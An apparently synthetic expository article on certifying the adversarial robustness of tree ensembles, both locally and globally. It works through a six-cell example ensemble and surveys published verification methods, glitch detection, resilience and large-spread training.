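# Global adversarial robustness of tree ensembles: certifying a model over its whole input space

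## Tree ensembles and the two robustness questions

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into a single prediction. Tree ensembles are used to filter spam, flag fraudulent payments and estimate credit risk. They do best on tabular data, where every input is a row of named values such as income or age. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) describes them as practitioners' preferred choice for such data.

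Like other classifiers, a tree ensemble may change its decision when its input changes slightly. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within stated limits can alter the decision. A local certificate covers one given input, while a global certificate covers every input in a stated domain, including inputs that nobody has collected. Global robustness requires a different kind of search to prove, and its obvious definition is too strict.

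### From thresholds to a score

A decision tree applies a branching series of comparisons to an input, which is a list of numbers called features. The top node compares one feature with a fixed threshold, for instance "is x1 at most 4?", and sends the input left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. The next node makes another comparison, and so on until the input reaches a leaf. The number stored at that leaf is the tree's output. Some trees compare combinations of several features at one node, but *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) notes that ensembles seldom use them.

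A single tree easily overfits, meaning it follows its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Ensembles counter this in two main ways. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages the outputs. Gradient boosting trains the trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, a widely used library, uses gradient boosting. Each round adds the tree that most reduces the training loss, with a penalty on the number of leaves and on large leaf values (Chen and Guestrin, 2016, *XGBoost*).

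Once training is over the difference hardly matters to a verifier. As Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, point out, both models compute a sum

F(x) = T1(x) + T2(x) + … + TB(x)

over B trees and then apply a simple final step, which for a forest is division by B. In the binary case the sign of the score F(x) gives the decision. Boosted models often pass the score through the sigmoid function to get a probability, but the sigmoid always increases, so a positive score and a probability above one half are the same event. A forest that decides by majority vote also fits, if each leaf holds +1 or −1.

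In XGBoost, each node also has a default direction, which an input follows when the value to be compared is missing. A claim about every point of a numerical domain therefore does not cover inputs with missing values unless it addresses them separately.

### A six-cell example

A very small ensemble shows how the pieces fit. It takes two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 10, so its domain is the square [0,10] × [0,10]. It has three trees with one comparison each:

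- Tree 1 gives −2 if x1 ≤ 4, otherwise +1.5.
- Tree 2 gives −1 if x2 ≤ 5, otherwise +1.
- Tree 3 gives 0 if x1 ≤ 7, otherwise +2.

The ensemble predicts class 1 if the sum is positive and class 0 otherwise. For example, the input (6, 3) gets 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5, so the prediction is class 1, with a sigmoid probability of about 0.62.

The thresholds at x1 = 4, x1 = 7 and x2 = 5 cut the square into six boxes. All inputs in the same box get the same score. For example, (4.1, 0.2) and (6.9, 4.8) are far apart, but every comparison gives the same result for both, so they reach the same three leaves.

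| | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 | 4 < x1 ≤ 7 | 7 < x1 ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 ≤ 5** | −3 (class 0) | 0.5 (class 1) | 2.5 (class 1) |
| **x2 > 5** | −1 (class 0) | 2.5 (class 1) | 4.5 (class 1) |

The predicted class changes only at x1 = 4. Crossing x1 = 7 or x2 = 5 changes the score by 2 but not the class.

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) calls such boxes cells and gives a formula for their number. If the trees use mj different thresholds on feature j, they cut its range into mj + 1 intervals, and the number of cells is the product of these counts over all features. In this example, that gives (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 cells. Ten features with twenty thresholds each already give 21 to the power 10, or about 17 trillion.

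One can also count the regions from the leaves. Three trees with two leaves each allow eight combinations of leaves, but two of these would need x1 to be both at most 4 and above 7, so six remain. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) on this observation. It goes through the trees one by one, tracks the box of inputs that reach the leaves chosen so far, and drops a combination as soon as its box is empty. Without this pruning, B trees of depth d would give 2 to the power d·B combinations. Even with it, they found the method practical only for low-dimensional data, with up to 25 trees of depth up to 20. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) names the exponential growth in the number of regions as the approach's main limit.

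The two ways of counting agree in the example because every tree has a single comparison. In deeper trees, the counts can differ. Vidal and colleagues extend every threshold across the whole space, but a threshold deep inside a tree affects only the inputs that reach it, so combining leaves may produce fewer, larger boxes. Either division can be used. Zhao and colleagues prove that the boxes built from leaves cover the whole input space, that no two of them overlap, and that all inputs in one box receive the same decision with the same confidence.

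Tree ensembles are attractive for global claims because a statement about infinitely many inputs becomes a statement about a finite, possibly long, list of boxes, each with a constant output. A neural network's output generally varies from point to point, so it has no such list.

### How large a change is

An adversarial change is an alteration that somebody makes to an input in order to get a different decision. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, give the example of malware that its author modifies slightly so that a classifier takes it for harmless software. To say that a change is slight one needs a distance, and the choice of distance amounts to a description of the attacker. Two distances matter most for tree ensembles:

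- L∞(x, x′) is the largest change to any single feature, max |xi − x′i|.
- L0(x, x′) is the number of features that differ, whatever the size of the differences.

Moving from (6, 3) to (5, 4) is a change of 1 under L∞ and 2 under L0, while moving from (6, 3) to (1, 3) is a change of 5 under L∞ and 1 under L0. An L∞ budget suits small errors spread over all the features, such as sensor noise, while an L0 budget suits an attacker who controls a few fields of a form and can write anything into them. The choice of norm can greatly change the robustness verdict. With an L0 budget of 1, an attacker can flip the example ensemble's decision at every input of the square by setting x1 to a value on the other side of 4. With an L∞ budget of 1, the attacker can flip it only at inputs near the line x1 = 4.

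The L∞ distance also makes sense only when the features have comparable units. In the loan classifier that Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration, income runs from 0 to 1000 and age from 0 to 100, so a change of 5 means very different things for the two. Their definitions therefore give each feature i its own limit εi. The L∞ distance is almost uninformative for yes/no features coded as 0 and 1 because, as Kantchelian and colleagues remark, the nearest input with a different class is always at distance 1.

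### One fixed input, or none

Write c(x) for the decision at x, D for the domain and ε for the perturbation budget, the largest change that the claim allows. The classifier is locally robust at x if

for all x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ c(x′) = c(x).

Here x is given and the search runs over x′ alone. For x = (6, 3) under L∞ with ε = 1, the attacker can reach x1 values from 5 to 7 and x2 values from 2 to 4. All of these points lie in the cell with score 0.5, so the ensemble is locally robust at x. With ε = 2, the attacker can reach x1 = 4 and drop the score to −3, so the ensemble is no longer locally robust at x.

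The smallest change that flips the decision at (6, 3) is therefore 2. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, call this quantity the minimal adversarial perturbation and use it to distinguish two kinds of evidence. A successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, finding the flip at (3, 3) shows that the minimum is at most 3. A proof of robustness gives a lower bound. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better attack might have succeeded.

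The usual way to assess a whole model is to repeat the local check on a set of test inputs and report the share that pass. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, saw two drawbacks in this. It checks only finitely many points in an infinite space, so the result may not hold for the rest. A sensible perturbation budget may also vary from point to point, since a point near a class boundary can tolerate only a small change. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the first drawback with a small constructed example, in which a decision tree is robust on 70 percent of one test set but on 40 percent of another whose points lie close to those of the first. Both sets could have come from the same data source, so someone who tested only on the first would considerably overestimate the model's robustness.

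The global question removes the dependence on a sample. Plain global robustness is the condition

for all x and x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ c(x) = c(x′).

The global condition differs from the local one only in that it must hold for all x. A verifier must now search for two inputs that are within the budget of each other but receive different decisions, with neither input given in advance. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes global robustness as a relational property, one that constrains how several runs of the model relate to one another. The condition is also too strict to use unmodified, since any classifier whose decision changes somewhere along a continuous feature violates it.

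Partly for that reason, "global robustness" has no single settled meaning. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several definitions and concludes that the field still needs a precise one. Katz and colleagues proposed a version that compares confidences instead of classes, requiring any two inputs within the budget of each other to receive confidences that differ by less than a set tolerance. This works better for a model whose output varies smoothly than for a tree ensemble, whose score jumps. In the example, (4, 5) scores −3 and (4.001, 5.001) scores 2.5. The gap stays at 5.5 as the two points move closer together, so the ensemble fails for any score tolerance below 5.5, however small the budget.

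The global search also takes more computation. A local check can ignore most of the model, because only a few leaves are within reach of the given input. Chen and colleagues first discard every leaf whose box does not meet the ball of radius ε around x, which for (6, 3) with ε = 1 leaves one of the six cells. A global check has no such ball, so it has to keep every leaf that the domain allows. It also needs two copies of the model, one for each input of the pair. Katz and colleagues had both difficulties with neural networks. Their 2017 solver could check local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen. Those figures are long out of date, but both difficulties apply equally to trees.

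### Proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a real violation. A certificate can be trusted only if the verifier is sound. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the model is robust.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani give a simple method that is sound but incomplete. It adds up the smallest leaf value of every tree, then the largest. The true score always lies between the two sums, and the computation time grows linearly with the number of leaves. For the example, the sums are −3 and 4.5, which happen to be exact. If tree 3 had its leaves the other way round, with +2 for x1 ≤ 7 and 0 above, the bounds would still be −3 and 4.5, but the lowest score any input could get would be −1. The bound of −3 combines tree 1's leaf for x1 ≤ 4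 with tree 3's leaf for x1 > 7, and no input reaches both. The score would therefore always stay above −2, but this method could not prove it. When VoTE checks the range of a model's outputs, it computes these bounds first and lists the boxes only if the bounds are too loose.

Complete methods usually hand the question to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues translate a tree ensemble into this form with one variable for each comparison, equal to 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it does not, and one for each leaf. For the example the comparison variables are enough. Let a, b and c be 1 when x1 ≤ 4, x1 ≤ 7 and x2 ≤ 5 respectively. The score is then

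F = 4.5 − 3.5a − 2b − 2c, with a ≤ b.

The constraint a ≤ b encodes the fact that if x1 is at most 4, it is also at most 7, and it removes the two impossible combinations out of eight. To find the nearest input with a different class, the solver minimises the distance from x while requiring F to have the opposite sign.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula that contains arithmetic has a solution. To check global robustness, one gives it the negation of the property: x and x′ lie in D, are at most ε apart, and receive different decisions. Any solution is a pair that violates the property. If the solver returns "unsat", no such pair exists and the property holds.

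Both kinds of solver face the same difficulty, since robustness verification for tree ensembles is NP-complete even in the local case. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same dilemma for neural networks, where complete verifiers need exponential time and incomplete ones lose too much precision to prove much about deep models.

Soundness also depends on how computers round numbers. Libraries differ in precision and in the order of operations; for example, a library may divide by the number of trees before or after summing their outputs. A score very close to zero could therefore have one sign in the proof and the other in the deployed program. To prevent this, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani made VoTE use the same 32-bit numbers and order of operations as the libraries whose models it checked.

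### Stable is not the same as right

Both formulas compare one of the model's decisions with another, and neither includes the true class. Calzavara and colleagues call a classifier stable on an input if no permitted change alters its decision, and robust on it if the decision is also correct. Local robustness as defined above is their stability. This difference in usage is easy to miss when comparing published figures, but it affects them. The share of test inputs on which a model is both stable and correct can't exceed its accuracy, while the share on which it is stable can.

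A more accurate ensemble may even be less stable. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained random forests to predict collisions between two vehicles, and counted the test samples around which no misclassification occurred within a margin of 0.05 on normalised inputs. A forest of 20 trees with depth up to 10 was 90.4 percent accurate, and 48.9 percent of the samples passed. With 25 trees of depth up to 20, accuracy rose to 94.5 percent and the share that passed fell to 29.6 percent. They suspected overfitting and retrained their models with noisy copies of the training data, which raised the share by up to 10.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

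On a test set, one can measure both stability and correctness, because each input comes with its correct class. Nobody has the correct classes for a whole domain, so a global certificate can certify only stability. Calzavara and colleagues observe that a classifier which always predicts the same class is stable on every input. Changing one leaf would turn the example ensemble into such a classifier. If tree 1 gave +1.5 on both sides of its threshold, every cell would score at least 0.5 and the ensemble would put the whole square in class 1. It would then satisfy plain global robustness for any budget and under either distance, but it would misclassify every input that belongs in class 0.

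## Certifying a published classifier around its test points

Several trained tree ensembles from Chen and colleagues' 2019 work are publicly available, and other researchers use them to test new checks. One classifies points from ijcnn1, a public two-class dataset, using 22 features. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, checked this classifier at 2,200 randomly chosen test points and found 258 violations of local robustness. If each violation belongs to a different point, the model is locally robust at about 88 percent of the points tested. Whether that is a good result depends on what the violations are and how well the test points represent the rest of the input space.

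### Finding the nearest flip

Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP model finds the exact minimal perturbation at a given input. For the small ensemble of the previous section and the input (6, 3), the comparison variables are a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, and the score is 0.5. To set a to 1, x1 must move from 6 to 4, a change of 2. To set b to 0, x1 must rise above 7, a change of just over 1, and to set c to 0, x2 must rise above 5, a change of just over 2. The solver finds the combination that makes the score no longer positive with the smallest perturbation.

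To avoid trying every combination, the solver first drops the requirement that the variables be whole numbers. The score 0.5 − 3.5a then reaches zero at a = 1/7, where the objective value is 2/7, or about 0.29. No real input corresponds to a fractional a, but the true minimum cannot be smaller than 2/7. The solver then splits the problem into two branches. With a = 0, the score stays at 0.5 or more for all values of b and c, so this branch has no solution. With a = 1, the smallest objective value is 2, which corresponds to a real input, (4, 3). Together the two branches prove that the minimum is 2.

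In a large model, the number of such splits can grow exponentially. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, still used this MILP model for exact checks. In random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9, they found that verification time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the number of trees and the depth. They also found that methods that quickly train accurate and robust models tend to produce models that are slow to verify.

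A single tree is far easier to certify than an ensemble, and Chen and colleagues gave a method whose running time is proportional to the number of nodes. The method starts at the root and narrows a box at every comparison, so that each leaf ends up with the box of inputs that reach it. For each feature, the gap between a test point x and a box is zero if x's value lies within the box's range, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearest end of that range. Under L∞, the distance from x to the box is the largest of these gaps. The minimal perturbation is the shortest distance from x to the box of any leaf with a different class.

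The six cells of the small ensemble could be the leaves of one such tree. Two of them belong to class 0. One is at distance 2 from (6, 3) and the other is just over 2 away, so the answer is again 2. Merging an ensemble into one tree is generally not worthwhile, because that tree may need a separate leaf for each of exponentially many regions.

For ensembles, Chen and colleagues turned the check into a graph problem. Every leaf whose box meets the ball of radius ε around x becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap. If a clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, contains one leaf from each tree, then some input in the ball reaches all of those leaves. This holds because boxes with parallel sides share a common region whenever every two of them overlap, which is not true of circles, for instance.

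For (6, 3) with ε = 2, x1 can range from 4 to 8 and x2 from 1 to 5. The attacker can reach both leaves of tree 1, both leaves of tree 3 and only the lower leaf of tree 2, so the graph has five nodes. Every pair of leaves from different trees overlaps except tree 1's leaf for x1 ≤ 4 and tree 3's leaf for x1 > 7. The graph therefore has three cliques with one leaf per tree, and their scores are −3, 0.5 and 2.5. Because one score is negative, the ensemble is not robust at this point.

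The algorithm builds the cliques one tree at a time, much as VoTE builds its boxes, but only inside the ball. With K trees, n leaves per tree and d features, it takes on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. The check takes polynomial time if there are only a few features. For an ensemble with 60 trees of depth 8 and 22 features, like the one for ijcnn1, the smaller bound is close to 10^99.

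Chen and colleagues added an approximate version of their verification method for large ensembles. It handles the trees in groups, adds up the worst score of each group, and merges groups to tighten the result. Stopping it early still gives a valid lower bound on the minimal perturbation. On a 200-tree model that recognises handwritten digits, it proved robustness for 78 percent of the test images at ε = 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the MILP search.

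Chandra and colleagues used treeVerification, the tool that accompanies Chen and colleagues' work. If they ran it in its approximate form, some of the 258 violations may be points that the tool could not prove robust, even though no nearby input changes the predicted class.

### Comparing the violations with the training labels

A flip near a test point can be correct. If a university admits every applicant above a cut-off grade, two applicants with nearly the same grade may fall on opposite sides of it, and a correct model has to treat them differently. To separate such cases from suspicious ones, Chandra and colleagues compared the labels of the training inputs within ε of each test point that had a violation.

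| Group | Training inputs within ε of the test point | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | at least two, with different labels | 35 | 14% |
| Unanticipated | at least two, all with the same label | 137 | 53% |
| Inconclusive | fewer than two | 86 | 33% |

At ε = 0.004, these counts match the published counts for the version of the classifier trained to resist attacks, which has 60 trees of depth 8. The version with ordinary training had 396 violations.

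Chandra and colleagues conclude from the anticipated cases that treating every robustness violation as an anomaly would raise many false alarms. On ijcnn1, this conclusion rests on only 35 of 258 cases. The proportion of anticipated violations varies widely among their other models. On a diabetes dataset, 389 of the robustly trained model's 392 violations were anticipated, while on a web spam dataset none of 461 were. Part of the difference comes from the budget. The diabetes check used ε = 0.036, nine times the value for ijcnn1, and a larger neighbourhood is more likely to contain training inputs of both classes. The density of the training data matters for the same reason.

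The middle group, unanticipated violations, consists of violations for which there is no reason in the training data. Despite the name, they may or may not be mistakes. Suppose that the small ensemble's class boundary at x1 = 4 is exactly right, and consider the test point (4.3, 2) with ε = 0.5. The decision flips at x1 = 4, which is within ε of the test point. If the only training inputs nearby are (4.2, 2.1) and (4.6, 1.8), both in class 1, the violation counts as unanticipated, although the model is correct on both sides of the boundary. The test also depends on the training data containing no outliers, since a single wrong label can move a violation from one group to another.

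All of these counts depend on the choice of ε. Gerlach and colleagues write that, as far as they know, researchers have chosen budgets arbitrarily for each dataset. They propose searching for the budget at which attacks succeed on about 10 percent of the inputs that an ordinary random forest classifies correctly. This makes budgets more comparable across datasets, but it bases them mainly on how fragile a model is, whereas a security claim needs a budget based on what an attacker can do.

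### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues propose a narrower sign of trouble, the glitch, in which a model's decision changes and then changes back as a single feature increases. In their example, a model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A cut-off grade can explain the first change but not the change back.

For a classifier, a glitch in feature i consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in that feature, with x between the other two. The outer inputs are at most ε apart and receive the same decision, while x receives a different one. The magnitude of a glitch measures how abrupt it is:

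min(|F(x) − F(x⁻)|, |F(x) − F(x⁺)|) / |x⁺i − x⁻i|

The smaller of the two jumps in the score counts, and a shorter distance gives a larger magnitude.

The small ensemble has no glitches, because raising either feature never lowers its score. It still violates local robustness all along the line x1 = 4. It would have a glitch if tree 3 gave −2 instead of +2 for x1 > 7. For x2 ≤ 5, the scores from left to right would then be −3, 0.5 and −1.5, so the decision would go from class 0 to class 1 and back. The smaller jump is 2 and the distance is just over 3, which gives a magnitude of about 0.67. A region that wide might well be a real pattern in the data. If tree 3's threshold were 4.1 instead of 7, the same rise and fall would happen within a distance of 0.1, and the magnitude would be close to 20.

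Chandra and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on a public breast-cancer dataset to estimate from cell measurements how likely a breast mass is to be malignant. One feature describes concave points on the cell boundary, a kind of deformity that usually makes malignancy more likely. When the researchers raised this feature from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, keeping all other features fixed, the model's output fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rose to 0.71. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

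However, the standard error of the cell radius is −0.6 in all three inputs, and a standard error cannot be negative, so no patient could have these measurements. A small positive value might still give the same three outputs, because a tree treats −0.6 like any other value below its lowest threshold for that feature. Chandra and colleagues do not report checking this. A solver can return impossible values unless the domain excludes them.

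The tool Vikriti extends Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP model. It searches for three unknown inputs, whereas the local search has one, so it needs three copies of the variables. The problem is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. On the robustly trained ijcnn1 classifier, Vikriti found the glitch with the largest magnitude in 401 seconds. It also took about half a minute per feature to decide whether a glitch with a magnitude above 0.001 exists anywhere. Twelve of the 22 features had one. The other ten had none, which is a global certificate for those features because it holds for every input and not only near test points. The SMT solver Z3 timed out on all 22 features.

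On a model with 1,000 trees and 357 features, Vikriti found glitches in 249 features, ruled them out in 106 and left two undecided, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per query. It did not finish searching for the largest glitch within that time, but the solver still returns the best one found.

Near the 2,200 test points of ijcnn1, glitches were much rarer than robustness violations. The robustly trained model had a third fewer robustness violations than the ordinary one, but no fewer glitches (34 versus 31).

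A glitch is better evidence of a fault than an ordinary flip, but it is not conclusive. In one of the ijcnn1 glitches that Chandra and colleagues plot, the labels of nearby training points explain the change in both directions. They suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but have not yet tested this. A reviewer of the 258 violations could reasonably start with the glitches, then go through the other unanticipated cases. The training data don't help with the 86 inconclusive cases, and only someone who knows the subject could judge them.

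### What the test points miss

Even a careful review of the violations covers only the neighbourhoods of the test points. In the small ensemble, with ε = 0.5 under L∞, an attacker can flip the decision wherever x1 is above 3.5 and at most 4.5. This strip makes up 10 percent of the square. If a tester draws 20 test points uniformly from the square, each misses the strip with probability 0.9, and all 20 miss it with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The tester would then report that the model is robust at every test point.

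Real test points come from the same source as the training data and tend to cluster, so a larger test set may not solve this problem as it soon would with uniform sampling. If hardly any real inputs have x1 between 3 and 5, even a huge test set may contain no point in the strip, but an attacker who can choose the starting input may well begin there.

Calzavara and colleagues address part of this with a measure called resilience. For each test point x, they consider the inputs that could have been sampled in its place, and write N(x) for the set of these neighbours. A classifier is resilient on x if it classifies x correctly and is stable both on x and on every input in N(x). Resilience requires only stability on the neighbours because their correct classes are unknown.

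In the previous section's example, a tree has 90 percent accuracy on two nearby test sets, but its robustness is 70 percent on one and 40 percent on the other. The attacker can change the two features by a total of at most 0.75. If each point's neighbours are the inputs within an L∞ distance of 0.5, resilience is 40 percent on both sets, so in this case the result doesn't depend on which test set is used.

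For some attackers, resilience is local robustness with a larger budget. Suppose the attacker on the small ensemble can change every feature by up to 0.5, and each test point could have been up to 0.25 away in every feature. A correctly classified point is then resilient exactly when no change of up to 0.75 per feature flips the decision, which any local verifier can check. This shortcut does not work in Calzavara and colleagues' experiments because their attacker can alter only a limited number of features, while a test point's neighbours can differ slightly in all of them.

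### Mapping the stable region

Calzavara and colleagues' data-independent stability analysis uses only the model, without test data, to compute a region in which the model is certainly stable. The analysis works with pairs of boxes. One box contains original inputs, and the other contains the places to which the attacker can move them. Each pair also has a number for the cost of the move. The analysis starts with the whole input space at the root of a tree and refines the pairs at each comparison.

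Tree 1 of the small ensemble splits on x1 at 4, and the attacker can change x1 by 0.5. An input can reach the left leaf if x1 is at most 4, or if x1 is between 4 and 4.5 and the attacker lowers it. It can reach the right leaf if x1 is above 4, or if x1 is between 3.5 and 4 and the attacker raises it. The tree is unstable on an input that reaches one leaf without an attack and can be moved by an attack to a leaf of the other class. These are the inputs with x1 between 3.5 and 4.5.

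For an ensemble, the analysis collects such strips from all the trees as candidates. For example, tree 2 contributes a strip around x2 = 5, but where x1 is above 4.5, the ensemble predicts class 1 on both sides of the threshold, so the analysis discards that part of the strip. If a box is too coarse for a decision, the analysis splits it and tries again. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the remaining boxes contain every unstable input, possibly along with some stable ones, so every input outside them is stable. The analysis has to run only once per model, and anyone can then compare any test set with the result. The classifier could also abstain on all inputs inside the remaining boxes.

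They tested the approach on four datasets with features scaled from 0 to 1, against an attacker who could alter one feature. To see how much robustness depends on the sample, they replaced every test point with a random neighbour and measured again, repeating this 100 times. On a diabetes dataset, with neighbours up to 0.04 away in each feature, the robustness of an ordinary seven-tree forest ranged from 63.0 to 70.1 percent. Its accuracy varied less, from 68.8 to 72.7 percent.

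Resilience can be much lower than robustness. On a dataset called Sensorless, a single tree of depth 5 had an accuracy of 100 percent to three decimals and was robust on 93.3 percent of the test points. With neighbours at most 0.03 away, the analysis proved resilience for only 39.9 percent. Calzavara and colleagues also built a test set from the least favourable of the sampled neighbours, and the tree was robust on 40.1 percent of it. Each failure on this set rules out resilience at the corresponding test point, so the true resilience is between 39.9 and 40.1 percent. For a forest of seven shallower trees on the same data, robustness was 98.5 percent, and resilience was between 91.2 and 93.5 percent.

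Ranking two models by resilience can reverse their order by robustness. On a breast-cancer dataset, one tree of depth 5 came from ordinary training and another from Treant, an algorithm that trains trees against attacks. Both were 95.6 percent accurate. The Treant tree was more robust, at 94.1 percent compared with 91.1 percent, but less resilient, at 79.3 percent compared with 87.4 percent. Someone using the usual test-set robustness score would have picked the Treant tree, though its result depended more on the particular sample.

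The analysis is practical only for small ensembles. Using 20 threads on the diabetes data, it took seconds for 9 trees of depth 3 and around 16 minutes for 17. The ijcnn1 classifier is far larger, with 60 trees of depth 8. Stopping the analysis early still gives valid lower bounds, and most of the improvement came within the first 120 iterations. Preliminary experiments with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 features, suggested that the method may not scale to such data. A resilience score also covers only the neighbourhoods of the test points, so it can miss an unstable region that contains no test point.

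### Training a model that is easy to check

One can also restrict the model instead of improving the verifier. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) call an ensemble large-spread if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the budget apart. A permitted change to one feature can then cross thresholds in at most one tree. In the small ensemble, x1 has thresholds at 4 and 7 in different trees, so the condition holds for any budget below 1.5. It fails with a budget of 2, since an attacker who starts from x1 = 5.5 can cross either threshold, but not both at once.

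Ordinary ensembles are hard to verify because an attack on one tree may undo an attack on another, so the verifier has to consider combinations. In a large-spread ensemble, successful attacks on different trees change different features, so the attacker can combine them without conflict. For a forest that decides by majority vote, the verifier finds the smallest attack on each tree separately, sorts these by size, and checks whether enough of them to win the vote fit together within the allowed perturbation. This takes on the order of N + m log m steps for a forest with N nodes and m trees.

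Ordinary forests do not meet the condition. In those that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees already broke it, because the trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Their training algorithm therefore starts with more trees than it needs, picks those with the fewest conflicts, and pushes the remaining thresholds apart by random amounts. It can fail, and moving the thresholds can make the model less accurate. The results for forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6, at the largest budget tested on each dataset, are as follows:

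| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 96% | 92% | about 51% | 89% |
| MNIST (digits 2 and 6) | 99% | 99% | about 67% | 94% |
| REWEMA (malware) | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the images, the restriction lowers accuracy only slightly and makes the models much more robust. On the two security datasets, it lowers accuracy by 9 or 10 percentage points, and for web spam robustness rises by only one point. The loss of accuracy is usually smaller with smaller budgets, and in most of the experiments it was at most 3 points.

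Verification takes much less time. For the MNIST forests, their verifier checked the whole test set in 129 seconds and settled every point. SILVA, an existing verifier for ordinary forests, took 14,448 seconds with a limit of one minute per point and left 190 points undecided. With ten minutes for each of those, it still could not settle 166. The two tools checked different models, so the comparison is between two ways of obtaining a verified classifier. Someone who has to certify an existing model, such as the one for ijcnn1, benefits from the faster verification only if they are willing to train a replacement.

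A replacement for a boosted model would also need a different algorithm. In a majority vote all trees count equally, so the attacker starts with the ones that take the smallest input changes to flip. In a boosted ensemble some trees shift the score more than others, and a large change that affects an influential tree may help the attacker more than several small changes that affect other trees. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues prove in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that local checks on large-spread boosted ensembles still take polynomial time under L∞. Changing one feature under L∞ does not limit changes to the others, so the verifier can take the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree and add up the effects. Under L0 and other distances that add up changes across features, the attacker has to choose which trees to target within the total change allowed, and the problem remains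 NP-hard. Calzavara and colleagues also give an algorithm for these cases, whose running time depends on the size of the numbers involved, and report that their methods can be up to 100 times faster than existing verifiers for boosted ensembles.

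## Why the plain global condition fails, and how abstention and confidence thresholds repair it

Plain global robustness requires any two inputs that differ by no more than the perturbation budget to receive the same decision. On an ordinary numerical domain, only a classifier that makes the same decision everywhere can satisfy this. Better training or a faster verifier would not help, because the problem is in the definition. Researchers have repaired the definition either by letting the classifier abstain on some inputs or by limiting the requirement to inputs it classifies with enough confidence.

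### A walk across the boundary

Suppose that a classifier is globally robust for some ε above 0 and still gives different decisions to two inputs, a and b. Let d be the distance between them. If the domain is a box, it contains the whole straight line from a to b. Choose a whole number n that is at least d/ε, and mark the points

zk = a + (k/n)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, n.

Neighbouring points are d/n ≤ ε apart, so by global robustness they have the same decision. Hence c(z0) = c(z1) = … = c(zn). But z0 = a and zn = b, so a and b have the same decision, which contradicts the assumption. The classifier must therefore be constant.

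In the small ensemble, (1, 3) belongs to class 0 and (6, 3) to class 1, at a distance of 5 under L∞. With ε = 0.5, the walk between them takes ten steps. The first six stay in class 0 and end at (4, 3), and the seventh reaches (4.5, 3), which is in class 1, so (4, 3) and (4.5, 3) are a violating pair. With ε = 0.001, the walk would take 5,000 steps, and one of them would still cross the line x1 = 4.

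The proof uses nothing specific to trees. It also works on any connected domain, because a chain of short steps joins any two of its points. Under L0 with a budget of 1, the walk from a to b changes one feature at a time, so it needs at most as many steps as there are features.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, reach the same result by considering a point where the class changes. They also show that some point fails local robustness for every ε above 0. In the small ensemble, (4, 3) is such a point, because it belongs to class 0 and any increase in x1, however small, changes the class to 1. In another example, they trained a linear classifier on five inputs with a single feature. It switches class at about 0.6946, and the nearest training input is 0.7. Checking only the training inputs would suggest that the classifier is robust for every ε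 below about 0.0054, but it is not robust for any ε above 0 at the point where it switches class.

### When features are discrete

The walk needs inputs between a and b. If x1 takes only integer values, the closest inputs with different classes have x1 = 4 and x1 = 5, at L∞ distance 1. The small ensemble therefore satisfies the plain condition under L∞ for every ε below 1. At ε = 1 it fails, and (4, 3) and (5, 3) are a violating pair. The other feature, x2, can stay continuous because the class does not depend on it.

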